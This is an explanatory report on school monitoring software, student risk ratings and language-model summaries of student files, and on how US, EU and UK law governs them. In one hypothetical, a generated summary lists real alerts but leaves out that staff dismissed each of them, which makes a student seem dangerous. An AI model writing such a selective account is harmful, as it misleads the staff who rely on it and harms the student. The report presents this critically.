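School staff often say that monitoring software helps students. Officials in Lawrence credit it with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Officials in Owasso believe it has saved lives, though they do not track how well it works. The Vancouver counsellor said that families often do not know their child is struggling until the school calls. In Highline, near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages for Gaggle to pick up, knowing that staff would read them.

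These accounts deserve weight, because a counsellor who has sat with a suicidal child after an alert knows that the alert was right. But they cannot show what would have happened without the alert. Some of those students would have told a friend or a parent, as the student who was writing to their mother seems to have intended. The accounts also leave out students whom the software missed or discouraged from asking for help.

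In 2023, the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of the software's benefits or risks, and no study that had comprehensively examined its effect on suicide prevention. In 2025, Bryan and Lurye still found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence. The software may still work, because deaths are so rare that even a large benefit would be hard to detect.

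If five students in 100,000 die by suicide each year and monitoring prevents a quarter of these deaths, a one-year trial would need about 4.4 million students with monitoring and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more students in total than Gaggle covers. A workable trial would have to measure something more common, such as hospital treatment for self-harm, and run for several years.

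Such a trial could introduce monitoring in randomly chosen schools first and in the others later. It would need outcomes from hospitals or confidential surveys, because a school with monitoring will discover more crises simply by looking for them. An independent clinician would also have to assess the student after each alert, and the researchers would have to check whether the software had failed to flag students who later harmed themselves. The comparison schools should also get some extra help. Vancouver paid $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of one more counsellor, so a district needs to know whether the software does more good than that counsellor would. A RAND researcher told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors to respond.

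### The sheriff's list in Pasco County

Monitoring software sends the police one alert at a time, but the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, went further and used school records to predict which children would become criminals. The Tampa Bay Times revealed in 2020 that the office had combined the school district's data on grades, attendance and behaviour with child-welfare records and its own files. Without families' knowledge, it used this data to keep a list of about 420 students it thought could "fall into a life of crime".

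The sheriff's office made its list without a language model, and the individual facts it used were ordinary. Schools collect grades and attendance figures to decide who needs a tutor, and a child's abuse is recorded so that adults can protect the child. The office treated both kinds of record as signs of a future offender. The student in the example record has falling grades and two behaviour referrals, which are two of the kinds of facts the office used.

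The sheriff's office said it used the list to help children, for example through mentoring. But it also ran a separate programme in which deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people it had labelled likely offenders, some of them teenagers. In 2021, the school district restricted the office's access to student data, and residents sued over the home visits with the help of the Institute for Justice, a non-profit law firm. In a December 2024 settlement, the sheriff's office admitted that the visits had violated the residents' constitutional rights and paid $105,000. The settlement did not cover the list of students, so no court decided whether the sheriff could use school records to make such predictions.

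### From scattered alerts to one account of a child

Pasco's analysts had to combine the records deliberately, but a language model that can search a student's file can do much the same whenever a staff member asks for a summary. Most of the features this would need already exist. Of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied, 12 offered a dashboard for tracking alerts and four offered a score for each student. PowerSchool advertises summaries of students' chats.

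Suppose the student in the example record has also triggered three alerts in two years: one for a history essay about a massacre, one for a search about how to help a friend who self-harms, and one for a joke about blowing up the chemistry lab. A different member of staff reviewed each alert and dismissed it. A generated summary could then read: "Repeated alerts for violence and self-harm since last year, alongside declining grades, behaviour referrals and social withdrawal." A program that checked this summary against the alert log would find no error, because every alert it mentions is real. But the summary makes the student sound dangerous because it leaves out what triggered the alerts and that staff dismissed all three.

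Chance alone will give some students a history like this. If the software wrongly flags one in 20,000 harmless items and scans 1,000 items per student each year, about 1.8% of students would have at least two false alarms after four years, or about 350 children in a district of 20,000. The true number would probably be higher, because the errors are not independent. A student who writes horror stories or reports for the school newspaper will trigger the software repeatedly for the same innocent reason, and the repetition makes the alerts look more convincing.

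There is a good argument for combining alerts, because three members of staff may each see a minor sign and dismiss it, while someone who saw all three would recognise a child getting worse. A language model could help by putting the dates and the student's own words side by side. Its summary would be fair only if it included the outcome of each alert, for example by describing the first alert as "a history essay, dismissed the same day".

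Many records lack an explanation of why an alert was dismissed. A counsellor who sees at once that an alert is about homework has little reason to write one, so the log may contain only the category "violence" and a date. When a new counsellor asks for a summary two years later, the model has no record that the alert was harmless, and the colleague who knew may have left the school.

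## United States law on student data and automated judgements

If a counsellor sends the example record to a vendor's language model and it returns "elevated risk of disengagement", no US federal law sets an accuracy standard for that rating. Older laws on school records, surveys and discrimination cover some of the counsellor's actions, and some states have added rules for vendors. In the second half of 2026, federal agencies strengthened parents' control over student data and weakened protection against racial bias.

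### Is the rating an education record?

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) applies to schools that receive federal education funds. It gives parents the right to see their child's education records and limits who else can see them. These rights pass to the student at 18, so the 14-year-old in the example does not have them yet, although a school may choose to grant some.

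The regulations on the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* page define an education record as one that is directly related to a student and maintained by a school or a party acting for it. A rating saved to the student's profile meets both conditions, even if a program wrote it and it is stored on the vendor's server.

It is less clear whether a rating is an education record if the counsellor reads it on screen and then closes it. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), which concerned students marking each other's work, the Supreme Court suggested that schools "maintain" records when they keep them somewhere like a records room or a permanent database. A federal court in California later held that emails about a student were not education records unless the school had put them in the student's file. By that reasoning, parents may have no right to see a chat answer that nobody saved, even if the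 counsellor acted on it. But if the vendor stores the chat for the school under the student's name, the chat looks much more like a record.

Private notes are exempt from FERPA if they are only a memory aid and nobody sees them except the writer's temporary substitute. TeachPrivacy's *What Are Educational Records According to FERPA?* gives the example of a professor's notes on class participation, which become education records once the professor shares them with administrators or stores them in the institution's systems. The comment "seems withdrawn since moving house" therefore became a record when a staff member entered it in the shared file. A counsellor who pastes private notes into a vendor's tool probably loses the exemption, because the notes are no longer in the counsellor's sole possession.

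### How a vendor may receive the file

Schools normally need a parent's signed consent before they disclose identifiable records. Vendors usually rely on an exception for "school officials", which can cover companies as well as teachers and counsellors. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* sets out the conditions. The company must do work for which the school would otherwise use employees, and must follow FERPA's limits on reusing the data and passing it on. The school must directly control how the company uses and maintains the records, decide that the company has a legitimate educational interest in them, and tell parents each year what criteria it uses.

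Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* quotes the reasoning behind the school official exception, that the company is "acting for" the school and not just selling to it. A counsellor who pastes the example record into a personal chatbot account would probably break the law, because the school has no control over what the chatbot company does with the record. A suitable contract can solve this problem, but it must also cover any other company whose language model the vendor uses, as Panorama uses Anthropic's.

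Schools can share records without consent if they first remove everything that identifies the student, but deleting the name may not be enough. The test is whether a reasonable person in the school community, without inside knowledge, could identify the student with reasonable certainty. In a small school, "14, moved house this year, two behaviour referrals" might describe only one child.

Another exception covers organisations that develop or validate predictive tests for schools. They need a written agreement and must destroy the identifiable data once they no longer need it for the study. A university could use this exception to compare a district's risk scores with what later happened to the students.

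None of these conditions requires the vendor's output to be accurate, so a company could comply fully with FERPA and still mislabel half the students in a district.

### Can a parent get the rating changed?

A school must give a parent access to their child's file within 45 days of a request, and must answer reasonable requests to explain and interpret it. If the file contains a language model's rating, the school may only be able to offer more generated text as an explanation. The regulations do not define what counts as an adequate explanation.

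Parents can ask the school to amend anything in the student's file that they believe is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of the student's privacy. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing. The person who conducts it may be a school official but must have no direct interest in the outcome, and must give a written decision based on the evidence presented. Parents who lose can add a statement of disagreement to the file.

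The Education Department has long held that this procedure corrects wrongly recorded facts and does not reopen grades, opinions or a school's substantive decisions. In *Tarka v. Cunningham* (1990), a federal appeals court likewise held that a student could use FERPA to contest whether a school had recorded a grade correctly, but not whether he deserved it. This view would probably give the following results for a generated summary of the example record.

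| Entry in the file | Could a parent get it amended? |
|---|---|
| "Attended 81% of days" | Yes. The correct figure is 88%. |
| "Suspended in the spring" | Yes. The student had no suspension. |
| "Two behaviour referrals" | Only if the count is wrong. Whether the student deserved them is the teachers' judgement. |
| "Seems withdrawn since moving house" | Probably not. It is a staff member's impression. |
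| "Grades fell because of the house move" | Perhaps. It presents a cause as fact without support, which is arguably misleading. |
| "Elevated risk of disengagement" | Probably not, unless the model used wrong data or misreported a calculated score. |

A parent could argue that the last entry is not an opinion. The law presumably exempts opinions so that educators rather than hearing officers make educational judgements, and no educator made this one. The school would reply that the counsellor adopted the rating by saving it. No court appears to have settled this, and the school's answer is weaker if the counsellor saved the text without checking it.

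Even if a parent's challenge succeeds, some copies may not be corrected. If staff have already pasted the phrase into a support plan, the parent has to find it there too. A statement of disagreement is somewhat better protected, because the school must include it whenever it discloses the disputed entry. A school that sends the rating to another vendor without the parent's statement would probably break this rule, and a generated summary could easily leave the statement out.

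Parents cannot sue a school for violating FERPA, because the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that the act creates no rights that individuals can enforce in court. Parents can complain to the Education Department, whose strongest sanction is to withhold federal money. The students suing over monitoring in Lawrence, Kansas, relied on the Constitution rather than FERPA.

Parents' access has also become a federal priority, mainly because of a dispute about transgender students. On 2 December 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that schools cannot use FERPA to withhold information about a child's gender identity from parents who request it. The opinion does not bind courts (Lumpkin, 2026, *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents*), but it indicates how the department will argue. California contends in a lawsuit that FERPA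 requires schools to disclose records only when parents ask.

A stored summary could expose private information about a student. For example, if a language model infers from a student's chats or essays that the student is gay, and someone saves that inference, a parent who requests the student's file can probably read it.

### Surveys about mental health

The low belonging score in the example record comes under a different law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA). It requires parental consent before a school makes students take part in a survey, analysis or evaluation that reveals information on any of eight sensitive topics. These include political beliefs, sexual behaviour and the "mental or psychological problems" of the student or family (Deseret News, 2026).

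Schools often treated wellbeing surveys as voluntary and let parents opt out. In a letter on 26 August 2026, the Education Department told schools that it would treat such surveys as "required" even when a school offers them as optional. *Mental health screenings, surveys require parental consent, Education Department says* (Modan, 2026) reports that students may feel influenced to answer when a school official hands out the form. Schools therefore need written parental consent in advance. *The Federal Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm The Bruman Group, describes the letter as a shift in how the department interprets the requirements.

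The letter also interprets "psychological problems" broadly, to include questions about emotional wellbeing and social functioning, according to Franczek's *ISBE and U.S. Department of Education Guidance on Student Mental Health Screenings*. A question about belonging could easily count. If so, a school that collected the example student's score without written consent already had a legal problem before any language model processed the score.

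It is less clear whether the law covers a language model that infers a student's mental state from essays and staff notes. Such an inference seems to be an "analysis" or "evaluation", but the statute prohibits schools from requiring a student to "submit to" one, and a student whose old file is run through a model may not have done so. If the law does not cover these inferences, a school would need consent to ask students how they feel but not to infer it with software, which would encourage schools to use the less reliable method.

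Requiring written consent also means that some children will be left out because their parents never return the form, and children whose problems are at home may be especially likely to be among them. The issue is pressing in Illinois, where districts will have to offer yearly mental health screening to students in grades 3 to 12 from 2027–28, provided a state screening tool is available. Under state guidance, permission to screen a student is separate from permission to store, share or act on the results, so a parent who agrees to a questionnaire has not agreed to let a vendor's model combine the answers with the student's grades.

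In July, the U.S. Department of Education announced that Burlington Public Schools in Massachusetts had violated the PPRA by ignoring parents' requests to keep their children out of a survey on risky behaviour. The terms it set for the district include submitting future surveys with sensitive questions to the department for review (U.S. Department of Education, 2026).

### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) regulates companies that collect personal data online from children under 13, so it does not protect the 14-year-old in the example. It would protect many sixth-graders, the age group Balfanz studied in Philadelphia. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. They now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties for purposes not integral to the service,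 and the FTC considers training AI to be one such purpose. They also cannot keep the data indefinitely.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) leaves in force the agency's existing guidance, which lets a school consent for parents if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. The FTC had proposed rules on when a school could authorise data collection in place of parents, but dropped them to avoid conflict with expected changes to the Education Department's FERPA regulations. Under the existing guidance, a school could consent to a homework assistant that summarises a ten-year-old's chats for a teacher, but a company could not rely on that consent to use the same chats to develop a commercial product.

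### When a flag discriminates

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination based on race or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Until July 2026, the Education Department's regulations also covered disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms one group more than another without adequate justification. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court had limited private lawsuits under Title VI to intentional discrimination, so individuals could not sue over disparate impact and depended on the department to act.

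The department removed the disparate-impact provisions on 23 July, with immediate effect and no public comment. It will now treat a policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. The department argued that the old standard had pushed schools into racial balancing. Sixty civil rights and education groups replied that discrimination is not always explicit. Under the change, a large racial gap in an early-warning system's false alarms, like the one in Wisconsin, would no longer be enough for a federal case.

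A school that uses a system with race as an input, as Wisconsin's had, can still face a claim of intentional discrimination. A language model that gives a worse rating when only the student's name changes is harder to classify, because the school may not know about the bias and courts usually look for intent in people. A school that finds the bias and keeps using the product would be in a worse legal position than one that never tested for it, which gives schools some reason not to test.

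A letter from the department on 18 August may discourage them further. According to Walsh (2026), the department told schools that considering data on the racially disparate impact of discipline policies violates federal law. An early-warning flag that leads to tutoring is not discipline, so the letter does not obviously prevent a school from comparing false-alarm rates by race. But a cautious lawyer might advise against the comparison, especially if the flags concern behaviour. An identity-swap test is easier to defend because it checks whether race was used as a reason, which the department itself opposes.

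The department has also withdrawn its one detailed explanation of how civil rights law applies to AI in schools. Its civil rights office published *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2024, with examples of uses that could lead to an investigation. *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reported on 3 December that the government had withdrawn a document on AI bias, almost certainly this one. It was among 118 that the department called "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). In November, the Justice and Education Departments had already withdrawn seven others, including guidance on English learners (The EDU Ledger, 2026, *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents*). The statutes have not changed, but districts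 now have less help in predicting how the department will apply them.

In its July 2025 letter on AI, the department told schools that they may spend federal grants on AI for purposes such as tutoring and advising, and listed principles for responsible use, but the letter does not fill the gap. The current administration wrote it and presumably still stands by it.

Disability law offers stronger protection. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers schools that receive federal money, and Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers public schools whether or not they do. Regulations under both laws prohibit methods of administration that have a discriminatory effect on disabled people, and the July change concerned only Title VI. Families can also sue, and in *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that had required schoolchildren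 to prove bad faith or gross misjudgement, a higher standard than other disabled people had to meet.

Such a claim might arise for Maria, the girl in Potkalitsky's essay whose medical absences put her on an at-risk list. If her illness counts as a disability and the school denied her a place on a course because she was on the list, her parents could argue that the school should have discounted those absences. The law also protects people whom others wrongly regard as disabled, so a student could have a claim if a generated summary described them as depressed and the school denied them an opportunity because of it.

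Ignoring a flag is also risky for schools, because they have a duty to identify children who may need special education. Illinois warns in its guidance that screening results can trigger this duty. A parent could later use a stored rating of "elevated risk" as evidence that the school had reason to evaluate the child and did nothing.

### What states forbid vendors to do

State student-privacy laws mostly regulate what companies do with the data. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act prohibits them from selling student information, using it for targeted advertising, or building a profile of a student except for school purposes. Illinois's Student Online Personal Protection Act has similar bans and also requires a written agreement with the school and prompt notice of a breach. New York's Education Law 2-d prohibits vendors from selling student data or using it for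 marketing, and requires them to encrypt it.

California's ban on profiles does not apply to those built for a school purpose, such as the profile an early-warning system builds of each student. These laws prohibit a vendor from selling the example student's rating to an advertiser, but they do not require the rating to be accurate.

Enforcement has mostly followed data breaches. In December 2024, an intruder used a stolen login to enter PowerSchool's customer support portal and copied records on tens of millions of students, including some medical information and Social Security numbers. The company paid a ransom, but months later extortionists contacted school districts with data from the same breach. A 19-year-old student from Massachusetts pleaded guilty and received a four-year prison sentence. Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025, accusing it of misleading customers about its security.

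Illuminate Education, which sold schools software for tracking grades, attendance and behaviour, had a breach in late 2021. The intruder used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. In November 2025, the company agreed to pay California, Connecticut and New York $5.1 million. In December, the FTC proposed an order concerning the data of about ten million students. The order would require Illuminate to set up a security programme, delete data it did not need and publish a schedule for deleting the rest.

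Both cases concerned stolen data, not false statements about students. But a deletion schedule also limits the harm from a wrong label, because a seventh-grade rating cannot influence an eleventh-grade summary if the vendor no longer has it. Districts can ask for such a schedule in their contracts without waiting for a regulator.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will regulate some automated judgements directly. Its new law, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. The old act would have required companies to assess the impact of their systems and take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) points out that the new law drops both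 duties, and that this may leave little of xAI's lawsuit to decide.

Colorado's new law covers technology that turns personal data into predictions, classifications, scores or similar outputs to help make decisions about people. It applies when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, including one about access to education. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* says that any influence that is more than trivial counts, which is probably a lower threshold than in the old act.

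The law's main protections would not apply if the example student's counsellor used the rating to offer a tutor, because the student would lose nothing. If the school used it to keep the student out of an advanced course, the student could be entitled to an explanation within 30 days. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami) lists further rights to see the personal data behind the decision, correct errors in that data, and ask for meaningful human review where "commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training and the authority to overturn the decision. As with FERPA, the right to correction covers the data used, such as the attendance figure, and may not extend to the rating itself.

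An exemption for summarisation tools that "present information for human review or administrative processing" could remove many generated summaries from the law. A vendor could say that its product merely summarises the file for a counsellor. That is fair if the product lists attendance figures and grades, but "elevated risk of disengagement" is a classification and should not be exempt just because it appears in prose. A summary without an explicit rating is harder to judge, because its choice of facts can influence the decision as much as a rating would.

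It is also uncertain whether the law covers public schools. It applies to those "doing business in Colorado", which describes a software company better than a school district. If the law covers only the vendor, the vendor would still have to document its system's intended uses, known risks and limitations for its customers. Families would then depend on the school to pass that information on, and could not count on the notice or the human review.

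The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January on what the notices contain, and Levi and Ghaemmaghami treat the law's start date as conditional on those rules being finished. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and until 2030 most violators get 60 days to correct the problem first. Families cannot sue under it but can still bring claims under existing discrimination law. In those cases, Colorado will divide liability between the vendor and its customer according to fault, and the vendor cannot use its contract to make the customer pay the vendor's share.

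## European and British law on student data and automated judgements

In the European Union, a counsellor who sends the example record to a language model must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost every organisation that handles information about people. Unlike the American laws, the GDPR requires this information to be accurate. A rating such as "elevated risk of disengagement" counts as the student's personal data as soon as the model generates it, even if nobody saves it to the file.

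The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. The EU has added the AI Act, which regulates the software itself, but its main rules for schools do not apply until December 2027.

### The school's legal basis

Every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases. State schools mostly rely on their "public task", which lets them use the data they need to do the work the law assigns them. An attendance register easily meets this test. Running a 14-year-old's homework chats through a language model may not meet it if the school could learn as much by talking to the student.

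Consent is a weak legal basis for schools to use student data, because families cannot easily refuse a school. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) after a school used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 students. The families had agreed, but the authority held that their consent was invalid because students depend on their school.

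A student can object to processing that a school justifies as a public task, and the school must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Students can also have inaccurate data corrected. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, but that candidates cannot use the right to correction to change wrong answers. As in the United States, the example student could get a wrong attendance figure corrected, but probably could not get the risk rating removed just by disagreeing with it.

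### When an inference becomes health data

The GDPR prohibits the use of data about a person's health, including mental health, unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

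If a model reads the note about the house move and writes "likely depressed", the school then holds health data, even if the student is well. "Absent for medical reasons" is also health data, but an attendance rate of 88% is not. The low belonging score and the phrase "seems withdrawn" are harder to classify. They describe feelings and conduct, not illness, but they become much more sensitive if the school collects them to screen for depression.

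The GDPR requires the same justification for inferring a student's mental health as for asking about it, so it avoids the possible gap in American law between the two.

A school must also assess the risks in writing before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. European regulators list nine warning signs and advise that two are usually enough to require an assessment. An early-warning system that uses wellbeing data has at least four: it scores people, involves children, uses sensitive data, and combines data from different sources. The school writes the assessment itself and doesn't have to publish it, so its quality depends on how seriously the school takes the exercise.

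### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. Recital 71, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, states that such decisions should not concern a child. Recitals are not binding by themselves, and Article 22 does not mention children, so regulators treat this as a strong warning rather than an absolute ban.

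In December 2023, the CJEU's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling, weakened the defence a school would normally use, that a teacher makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted her data, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

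According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the court relied on the German judges' statement that an insufficient score led lenders to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It was also concerned that people would otherwise lose their right to learn the logic behind the decision, since the lender did not know the formula and the agency would not have to explain it to them. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

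Suppose a school's software recommends keeping the example student out of an advanced mathematics course, and the teacher follows such recommendations 97 times out of 100. Exclusion from the course could easily count as a significant effect, and 97% is similar to the lenders' "almost all cases". But a high rate of agreement does not prove that the teacher relies on the software, because a teacher who reads every file and independently reaches the same conclusion has made a real decision. Spending ten seconds on each file, or agreeing just as often when the recommendation is wrong, would suggest that the teacher does rely on it.

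If a flag leads only to a conversation or an offer of tutoring, its effect on the flagged student is probably too small for Article 22 to apply. Students who are not flagged may have a better argument. A school that gives tutors only to flagged students denies them to everyone else, usually without a teacher reviewing those students' files. When the system misses a student who needs help, the refusal can therefore be fully automated, even if staff carefully check every flag.

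In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that where Article 22 applies, people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result. It suggested that one way to explain this is to show how different data would have changed the result. A school could do that by rerunning the record without the note about the house move. The model's own account of its reasons would not be enough, even if it were plausible.

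### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes heavy duties on systems it calls "high-risk". Its Annex III gives an exhaustive list of four high-risk uses in education: deciding admission or assigning students to institutions and programmes, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

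The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give examples of each use. None of the education examples covers dropout prediction or wellbeing flags, but the closest ones suggest the following answers.

| What the software does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts dropout so that a counsellor can offer help | Probably not | The draft excludes learning analytics that track engagement and progress and inform teachers. |
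| Flags low wellbeing from surveys and notes | Probably not | None of the four uses covers wellbeing as such. |
| Summarises the file before a meeting with parents | Probably not | The summary does not help set a grade or a placement. |
| Reports strengths and weaknesses that a teacher uses to set final grades | Yes | It helps evaluate learning outcomes. |
| Recommends a course level or a special-education placement | Yes | It assesses what level of education the student should receive. |
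| Scans chats for bullying or self-harm | Probably not | The rule on prohibited behaviour covers only tests. |

The same model processing the same record can be classed as high-risk or not, depending on the purpose the vendor declares. A school that uses a tool sold for "insights" to place students could take on the vendor's legal duties as well as its own.

Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. The draft treats placement tools as high-risk even though teachers can override them, but it excludes learning analytics partly because these tools generally do not make final decisions. These positions are hard to reconcile, since a dropout score that regularly leads to students being moved into a different programme is hard to distinguish from a placement tool. The Commission may resolve this in the final guidelines, which it planned to adopt by the end of 2026, according to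 Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

A vendor whose product falls under one of the four uses can claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as sorting applications by the grade applied for. The exemption never applies to profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates something personal, such as someone's performance, health or behaviour. Using the example record to recommend a course level is profiling, so the vendor of a summary that does this could not claim the exemption by arguing that the summary only prepares for the teacher's decision. Colorado's new law has an exemption for summarisation tools that might cover such a summary.

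Profiling removes the exemption but does not add uses to the list. A dropout score is plainly profiling, but it remains outside the high-risk rules if its use is not among the four in Annex III.

### Duties that schools do not yet have

Vendors of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, check their data for bias, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. Schools will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to intervene, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell students when it helps to make decisions about them. State schools will also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

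These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason was that vendors lacked technical standards to check their products against. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one standard, on quality management.

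Products already in schools may have longer to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems that reach the market before December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies them later. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A state school is probably a public authority. If it buys a placement tool now and the vendor doesn't substantially modify it, the student in the example record will be 17 or 18 before the rules apply to the tool.

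The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias, though it does not require anyone to do so. Ethnicity has the same special protection as health data, which can discourage a school from comparing false alarms between ethnic groups. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that vendors and schools may now use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. They must first establish that artificial or anonymised data would not work, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

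### The ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned software that infers emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 bases the ban on the technology's limited reliability and the imbalance of power between a school and its students.

The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) explains that software may, for example, detect that a job candidate is smiling but may not conclude that the candidate is happy. The guidelines count typing patterns as biometric data but exclude written text. A homework assistant may therefore infer frustration from a student's words, but not from the rhythm of their typing.

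Leaving text out of the ban makes little sense as a judgement about reliability, because Ding and colleagues found that language models can also fail to infer feelings from text. Students also depend on their school just as much when software analyses their essays as when it analyses their faces. A better defence is that teachers have always read essays for signs of distress, and a ban that covered text could stop software from alerting them to a suicide note, unless the safety exception applied.

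The guidelines are not binding, so a court could apply the ban beyond biometric data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban refers to "AI systems to infer emotions", while the mention of biometric data is in the act's separate definition of "emotion recognition". The medical and safety exception is narrow. According to the guidelines, it does not cover general wellbeing monitoring such as detecting stress, so a school could not rely on it to track students' moods through their webcams.

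For now, the ban does not apply to the example record because the record contains only numbers and text. Using a model to infer from "seems withdrawn" that the student is sad must still comply with the GDPR.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule on automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. An English school may now let software make a significant decision alone, provided the school tells the student about it and lets them comment, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

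The stricter approach still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, allows these decisions only with explicit consent, or where there is a substantial public interest and the decision is also either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. A decision about the example student based on attendance and grades would fall under the looser rule, but the stricter one would apply if the school added a counsellor's note about depression.

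British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after the UK left the EU, but the ICO's draft would cover many of the same cases. It calls for a reviewer in every case who understands the system's limitations, considers the underlying data and has the authority to change the outcome, so occasional spot checks are not enough. A teacher who approves a list without opening the files would not meet this standard.

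A generated summary will often fall outside these rules. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of using AI to summarise a meeting, which in most cases has no significant effect on anyone. A summary of a child's file could have a significant effect if the school uses it to decide on a placement.

The ICO is stricter about children than the new act is. A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* reports that in May 2026 the ICO advised organisations to avoid profiling children or making automated decisions about them "wherever possible". An early-warning system profiles children by design, so a school needs a good reason to use one. The ICO is preparing a statutory code on AI and expects to write another on educational technology. These codes may clarify what counts as a good reason.

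### Safeguarding and its limits

English schools have a legal duty to safeguard their pupils, and under statutory guidance they should filter and monitor what pupils do online. England's product safety standards for AI also set expectations for suppliers. Data protection law allows a school to use sensitive data without consent to protect a child from harm, for example when asking for consent would put the child at risk. But the school may collect only the data it needs, and it needs a new justification to use that data for a purpose incompatible with the original one.

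Sending a self-harm alert to the staff member responsible for safeguarding fits these rules well. A school would find it much harder to justify using the same alert in a dropout score two years later, or in a summary that every teacher can read. It would have even less reason to show a mathematics teacher alerts that staff had already dismissed.

School software makes this kind of reuse easy. Privacy International's *From Playground to Database* describes how English schools' information systems combine attendance, behaviour, health and safeguarding records, and how some suppliers are adding AI search and chatbots. It also reports that some schools were told they could guess a pupil's ethnicity when parents did not provide it. Comparing false alarms across ethnic groups would then rely partly on guesses.

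English state schools nevertheless have a stronger legal reason than American ones to make that comparison. Public bodies in England must consider how their policies affect different groups. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A school that bought a risk score without checking it for such bias would be open to a similar challenge.

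### The same student in three places

The table compares the protection the 14-year-old in the example record would have in December 2026.

| | EU | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask to see the rating? | The student, or a parent acting for them | The student, or a parent acting for them | The parents, until the student is 18 |
| May software infer a mental health problem? | Only under an exception for health data | Only under an exception for health data | No clear federal rule |
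| May software infer emotions from a face or voice? | No, with medical and safety exceptions | No specific ban | No specific federal ban |
| May software alone refuse a place on a course? | Prohibited in principle | Yes, with safeguards, unless it uses sensitive data | No general federal rule |
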